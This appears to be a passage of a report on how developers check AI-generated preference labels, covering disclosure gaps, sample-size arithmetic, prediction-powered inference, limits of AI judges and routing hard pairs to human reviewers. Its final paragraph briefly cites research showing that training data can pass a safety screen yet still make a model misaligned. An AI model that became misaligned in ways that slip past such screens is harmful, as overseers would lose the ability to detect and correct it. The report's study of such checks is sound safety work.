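If a system card doesn't mention an agreement rate between AI and human labels, readers can't tell whether the company measured one. A company that compares thousands of AI labels with human ones every week could publish the same system card as a company that never does. An explicit refusal to give details is easier to interpret. Anthropic confirmed to Stanford CRFM that it uses human-generated data but declined to elaborate, so readers at least know that the work exists.

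Anthropic published such a rate for its human labels in 2022. The company probably still measures label quality in some way, but that is a guess, and outsiders can't use a private measurement to judge the labels.

The table covers only Anthropic and the *Safe RLHF* team. The absence of OpenAI, Google and Moonshot doesn't mean they disclose nothing or check less.

| Source and data | Agreement with human labels | Share reviewed by people | Reviewers' qualifications |
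|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, human labels, 2023 | At least 90% required | At least 10% of each batch | Researchers |
| Bai and colleagues, AI harmlessness labels, 2022 | Tested on separate pairs only | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, rankings for character training, 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | "Human researchers", no further detail |
| Stanford CRFM, data for Claude 4, 2025 | Not asked | Not asked | Data sources and instructions not disclosed |
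| Kutasov and colleagues, AI-written answers, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, passages on workers and training review for Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for labels | Not disclosed |

The last row describes a model from July. Anthropic has since released newer models, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and its practice may have changed.

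Outside assessors could verify a developer's label checks without the labels being made public, but they would need access to the labels. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself and thanks external testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, for assessing the model. It doesn't mention access to training labels in its general description of that testing, so it is unclear whether any assessor has it. A tester who can only question the finished model might discover that it flatters users. To find the cause, the tester would need to see the labels, the principle behind each one and a sample of human judgments on the same pairs. Without these, the tester couldn't tell whether the labeler misread a principle, the principle itself rewarded flattery, or the crowdworkers rewarded it.

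## How much human checking is enough

The number of AI labels that people should check depends on which errors the check should find, so a fixed share such as 1% may be far too many or far too few. A few hundred labels are enough to estimate how often the AI labeler agrees with people overall, but they may include no conversations about suicide or weapons.

### What a sample can detect

If reviewers check a random sample of n labels and agree with a share p of them, the 95% margin of error on that share is approximately

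1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If humans check 400 AI-generated labels and agree with 80% of them, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the agreement rate for the whole dataset is probably between 76% and 84%. Halving the margin requires checking four times as many labels.

The size of the dataset barely affects the precision of the estimate unless the sample covers a large part of the dataset. Checking a fixed share of labels, as in the 10% review in *Safe RLHF*, therefore gives very different precision in different batches. If reviewers agree with 90% of the labels, a 10% sample from a batch of 500 has a margin of error of about eight points. A 10% sample of Anthropic's 182,831 harmlessness labels from 2022 would have a margin of less than half a point.

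The table gives approximate sample sizes for several questions. All are larger than the 50 to 100 items that a replacement test usually needs.

| What the developer wants to know | Labels to check |
|---|---|
| Overall agreement near 80%, to within 4 points | 400 |
| Overall agreement near 80%, to within 1 point | 6,150 |
| Agreement under each of 16 principles, to within 4 points | 6,400 |
| Whether a new labeler has lowered agreement from 80% to 77% (with an 80% chance of noticing) | 2,900 from each labeler |
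| Whether fewer than 1 in 1,000 labels are wrong, if the check finds no errors | 3,000 |

If a developer spread 400 checks over 16 principles, each principle would get 25 checks, with a margin of error of about 16 points. A labeler could badly misread one principle without the developer being able to tell.

A check that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. Suppose reviewers check a random 1% of the 182,831 labels, or 1,828, and find nothing wrong. Each label had a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. If 300 labels were wrong, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident only that no more than about 300 labels are wrong.

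Reviewers are very likely to dispute some preference labels, because they make mistakes too. Suppose the AI labels are right 98% of the time, the reviewers are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,828 checks, the reviewers would dispute about 124 labels, and in about 90 of those cases the reviewers would be wrong. Someone else should look at the disputed labels before the developer counts them as AI errors. Real reviewers are probably less than 95% accurate on ordinary pairs, given how often people disagree about such pairs.

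### Rare and high-stakes categories

A category that makes up 0.1% of the same dataset has about 183 labels. A 1% check would include about two of them, with a 16% chance of including none. Even if half of the category's labels were wrong, reviewers would have a 40% chance of seeing none of the wrong ones. The overall agreement rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it would fall by only 0.1 percentage points even if every label in the category were wrong.

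Developers can fix this by checking a much larger share of the rare category. Suppose reviewers still check 1,828 labels, but 100 come from the rare category and 1,728 from the rest. They find that 30 of the 100 are wrong, and 173 of the 1,728 (10%). Adding these up gives an error rate of 11.1%, which is too high because the sample contains about 55 times as many rare labels as a random one would. The developer has to weight each category by its true share of the data:

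0.001 × 30% + 0.999 × 10% = 10.02%

The developer now knows that about 30% of the labels in the rare category are wrong, give or take six points. The margin of error for the rest of the data grows only slightly, from 1.38 to 1.41 points.

Separate samples also help when a labeler is much more accurate on some kinds of pairs than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that this unevenness can make estimates biased or unstable. Its method uses the AI judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate, and one version lets those rates vary between parts of the data.

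Rare cases are hard to sample because someone has to find them first. A keyword search will find a user who writes "suicide" but may miss one who only mentions giving away their belongings. Labels the search misses stay in the general pool, where reviewers check about one in a hundred. Having several people judge each label also seems sensible for high-stakes categories, since even the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed more about suicidal thoughts than about ADHD.

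### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Besides checking the labels, developers may use an AI labeler to measure something about the trained model, such as how often its answers are harmful. The labeler can judge 100,000 answers cheaply, but its mistakes distort the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction. People label a small random sample of the same kind of answers, and the researchers subtract the AI labeler's average error on that sample:

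corrected rate = AI rate on all answers − (AI rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

Suppose the AI labeler flags 12% of 100,000 answers as harmful. People and the labeler both judge another 500. Both flag 7% of these, the AI alone flags 5%, and people alone flag 2%. The AI therefore overcounts by three points, and the corrected rate is 12% − 3% = 9%. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(V_difference / 500 + V_AI / 100,000)

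V_difference is the variance of the gap between the AI label and the human label on the same answer (0.069 here), and V_AI is the variance of the AI labels (0.106). The margin of error using both sets of labels is 2.3 points. The 500 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 9% with a margin of 2.5 points, so the 100,000 AI labels added about as much precision as 90 more human labels would have. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample, so using a million AI labels would barely reduce it.

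*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by adjusting how much weight the AI labels get. The best weight in this example is about 0.56, which reduces the margin to 1.9 points. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 840 human labels.

The correction works even if the AI labels are poor, though they then add no precision. But according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this holds only if the predictions are independent of the data used to correct them. A developer could easily break this condition by trying ten prompts and keeping the one that agrees best with the 500 human labels. The labeler would then look more accurate on those 500 answers than on the other 100,000, and the correction would be too small. Lee and colleagues chose their best prompts this way, so correcting their labels would require a fresh human sample.

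The method also treats the human labels as the truth. If crowdworkers overlook a kind of harm, the corrected rate will omit it too.

### How many human labels a model can save

Small savings like these turn out to be hard to avoid. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that an AI judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the human scores and the AI scores. With unlimited AI scores, each human label is worth up to

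1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the AI's help. The proof shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 for such a judge, so a human label can never be worth more than two. It has several conditions:

- The human score for each answer is yes or no, such as harmless or harmful. The main proof assumes the same of the AI score, though a further result extends the limit to graded AI scores for prediction-powered inference.
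- People label a uniformly random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.
- The method uses only the scores and doesn't try to model which prompts the judge gets wrong.
- The judge agrees with the human scores at least half of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

The example of the flagged answers doesn't meet the last condition. People consider 91% of the model's answers harmless, and the labeler agrees with people on 93%, so the labeler makes 7/9 as many mistakes as the model (7% against 9%). For a judge that makes a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, Dorner and colleagues prove a looser cap on the gain of 2/ε, which is about 2.6 here. The gain was 1.7, even with the best weight.

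The strict limit does apply when a developer audits a preference labeler with a second model that is no more accurate than the labeler. Suppose each model is right on 80% of pairs, and the developer would need 400 human checks to estimate the labeler's accuracy without the auditor. If the two models' errors are independent, the formula gives about 294 checks with the auditor. If the models share many mistakes and agree on 90% of pairs, the developer still needs about 375, so the auditor saves little human checking.

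Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings in human labels on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With yes-or-no AI scores, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little. The models are now old, but the proof depends only on how good the models are relative to each other. Newer judges could save more labels if judging an answer is much easier than writing it.

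A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that AI labels will reduce the human checking needed, because when harmful answers are rare, even random flags can match people's labels more than 90% of the time.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that a judge ranks models correctly. With 95% agreement, the judge's estimate for each model could be five points too high or too low, so the judge is only certain to rank two models correctly if their true scores differ by more than ten points. Dorner and colleagues point out that the errors can systematically hurt better models, because the judge marks a correct answer wrong when it gets the question wrong itself. If several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, and each also correctly answers some that the judge gets wrong, the judge will rank them in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

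### Where human effort helps most

Developers can't avoid human labels, so how people make them matters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train preference models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked part of the data. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgment themselves.

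The researchers then relabeled the human-checked pairs using four methods and compared the results with the original human labels. They separated objective pairs, such as those that depend on a fact or on whether code works, from subjective ones.

| Method | Agreement, objective | Agreement, subjective |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone, without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI and people | 87% | 77% |
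| AI and people, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

AI and people together beat people alone by six points on objective pairs but by only one on subjective pairs. This makes sense because a search engine helps with checking facts, such as dates, more than with deciding whether a poem is moving. The researchers retrieved similar pairs that people had already labeled and put them in the AI labeler's prompt as examples.

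The comparison gives the combined methods an advantage. The original labels came from people who could use AI tools, so they should be closer to what people and AI produce together than to what people produce alone. The retrieved examples came from the same human-checked set, so the labeler could see how these annotators had decided similar cases. Showing it such examples is a good way to teach it one team's standard, but the 93% and 84% may not hold for other annotators. Annotators also discarded pairs they couldn't decide, which probably raised all four rates.

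Liu and colleagues also tested whether the checking made better preference models. Filtering new pairs with AI alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points over the starting model, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. A separate experiment varied what the annotators had to work with:

- When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. This could be chance, since the sets of pairs in the experiment themselves differed by up to 0.6.
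- When they also saw AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, it rose by 1.1.
- With the full procedure, including search engines and language models, it rose by 3.2.

A developer who pays for quick, unaided votes may therefore get little for the money.

People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs in full, which is under 2% of the final 26 million. The real number may be much lower, around 100,000 at the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for nine months. The human labels still had a large effect because they also guided the AI labelers and trained a model that filtered the rest. After eight rounds, the version with human guidance averaged 83.0 on the benchmarks, compared with 74.5 for a version that used only AI filtering.

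The researchers then had people check samples of the automatic filter's decisions. People agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. If the 86% held for all 26 million pairs, people would dispute about 3.6 million of them. The resulting preference models still did very well, so a developer may not need a dataset that is close to error-free.

Adding human-labeled pairs to AI-labeled ones seems to help less than using people to guide and correct the AI. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI data bought with the same budget. They estimated that a human-labeled pair cost $1.30 and a pair both written and labeled by models cost one to two cents. On helpfulness, models gained little from more than a few hundred dollars' worth of AI data. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, when it beat the best AI result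 for two of the three models tested. On summaries, human data never matched AI data.

Mixing human and AI data at a total cost of $13,000 didn't combine their strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, while human data alone won 59% and AI data alone won 72%. A language model judged these comparisons. On 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with two of the researchers 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The AI data also contained answers from a newer model than most of the human data did, so the study compares whole datasets and can't isolate the effect of the labels.

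At about one cent each, 182,831 AI-written and AI-labeled pairs would cost around $1,900. Having people check 1% of them would cost $2,400 at $1.30 per pair, or between $180 and $1,300 at the 10 to 70 cents that Liu and colleagues estimated for their annotations. Even a small human review can therefore cost as much as all of the AI labeling, although either sum is small for a company that trains large models.

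### Sending difficult pairs to people

Instead of checking pairs at random, a developer can send people the ones that the AI labeler probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe one such method:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and the researchers train a preference model on its labels.
2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the preference model's scores support GPT-4o's choice.
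3. They trust the labels with strong support and reverse those that the scores strongly contradict.
4. People label some of the doubtful pairs in between, starting with those whose labels look most likely to be wrong.
5. The researchers train a new preference model on the trusted labels and the human ones, counting each human label several times, and repeat the process.

On Anthropic's preference data, accuracy against human labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people had labeled only 6% of the pairs. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had labeled 7%. When people labeled randomly chosen pairs instead, the gain was about a sixteenth as large on Anthropic's data and a fifth as large on the summaries.

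Random relabeling does little because most of the labels are already right. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, having people redo a random 6% corrects only 1.5% of the dataset. Even if every label they redid were wrong, they would correct no more than 6%. Most of the 15-point gain must therefore have come from the preference model, which applied what it learned from the human labels to similar pairs.

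The gain may be smaller with ordinary crowdworkers, whose labels are probably less consistent than the human labels in this experiment. Accuracy here was near 90%, while Lee and colleagues' small preference models reached 72% to 76% on crowdworkers' labels from the same source. Xu and colleagues also trained language models on the improved labels, and these won slightly more comparisons than models trained entirely on human labels (58.1% against 55.7% on Anthropic's data). But Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons, so this isn't evidence that people would prefer these models.

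The main weakness of routing is that it relies on the AI labels being right wherever the preference model is confident, and the model learned from those same labels. If GPT-4o consistently favored answers that begin with an apology, the preference model would score those answers higher too, and the affected pairs would look reliable. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a few of the confidently labeled pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset the size of Anthropic's, that would be at most 183 labels. If reviewers found no errors, up to 1.6% of the confident labels could still be wrong, and a bias that affected only a rare category would probably go unnoticed.

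A labeler can also abstain when its confidence is low. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), cheaper models judge the easy pairs and pass the others to stronger models. On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes comparing chatbots' answers, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement with people while labeling almost 80% of the pairs. GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement when it had to label every pair. A developer could send the remaining pairs to people. Leaving them out would be risky because judges that abstain more often on some models' answers than on others can bias a comparison between the models, as Dorner and colleagues warn.

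Companies already use similar methods outside preference labeling. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an e-commerce data labeling system that estimates whether a quick AI answer is enough, the model should reason first, or a person should decide. The developer sets a budget for human review in advance and uses the human labels to improve the prompts and rules.

A simpler policy is to have several models label each pair and send people only the pairs on which they disagree. This misses the errors that the models share. In the earlier example, two labelers are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, people would review 320 of every 1,000 pairs and catch 160 of each labeler's 200 errors. If the labelers share so many mistakes that they agree on 90% of pairs, people would review only 100 pairs and catch only 50 of each labeler's errors. The more mistakes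 the models share, the fewer pairs people review and the fewer errors they catch.

Checking a random 100 of the 900 pairs on which the models agreed would expose the problem, since about 17 of the 100 would be mislabeled. A developer who sends difficult pairs to people should therefore keep part of the budget for random checks, including some of labels on which every model agrees.

### What label checks cannot detect

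The agreement rate from a random sample describes only the set of labels the sample came from. If the developer changes the labeler, rewrites a principle or starts collecting answers from a better model, the old rate may no longer apply. Reinforcement learning also changes the answers the preference model scores. Developers can partly solve this by drawing new samples as training proceeds.

Checking more labels doesn't reveal errors that the reviewers would make themselves, even if they check all 182,831 instead of 400. Finding those errors takes better-qualified reviewers or outside evidence.

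Correct labels don't guarantee a good model. A label records which of two answers is better, but the better answer may still teach the model something the developer didn't intend. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so developers need to test the trained model as well as check the labels.
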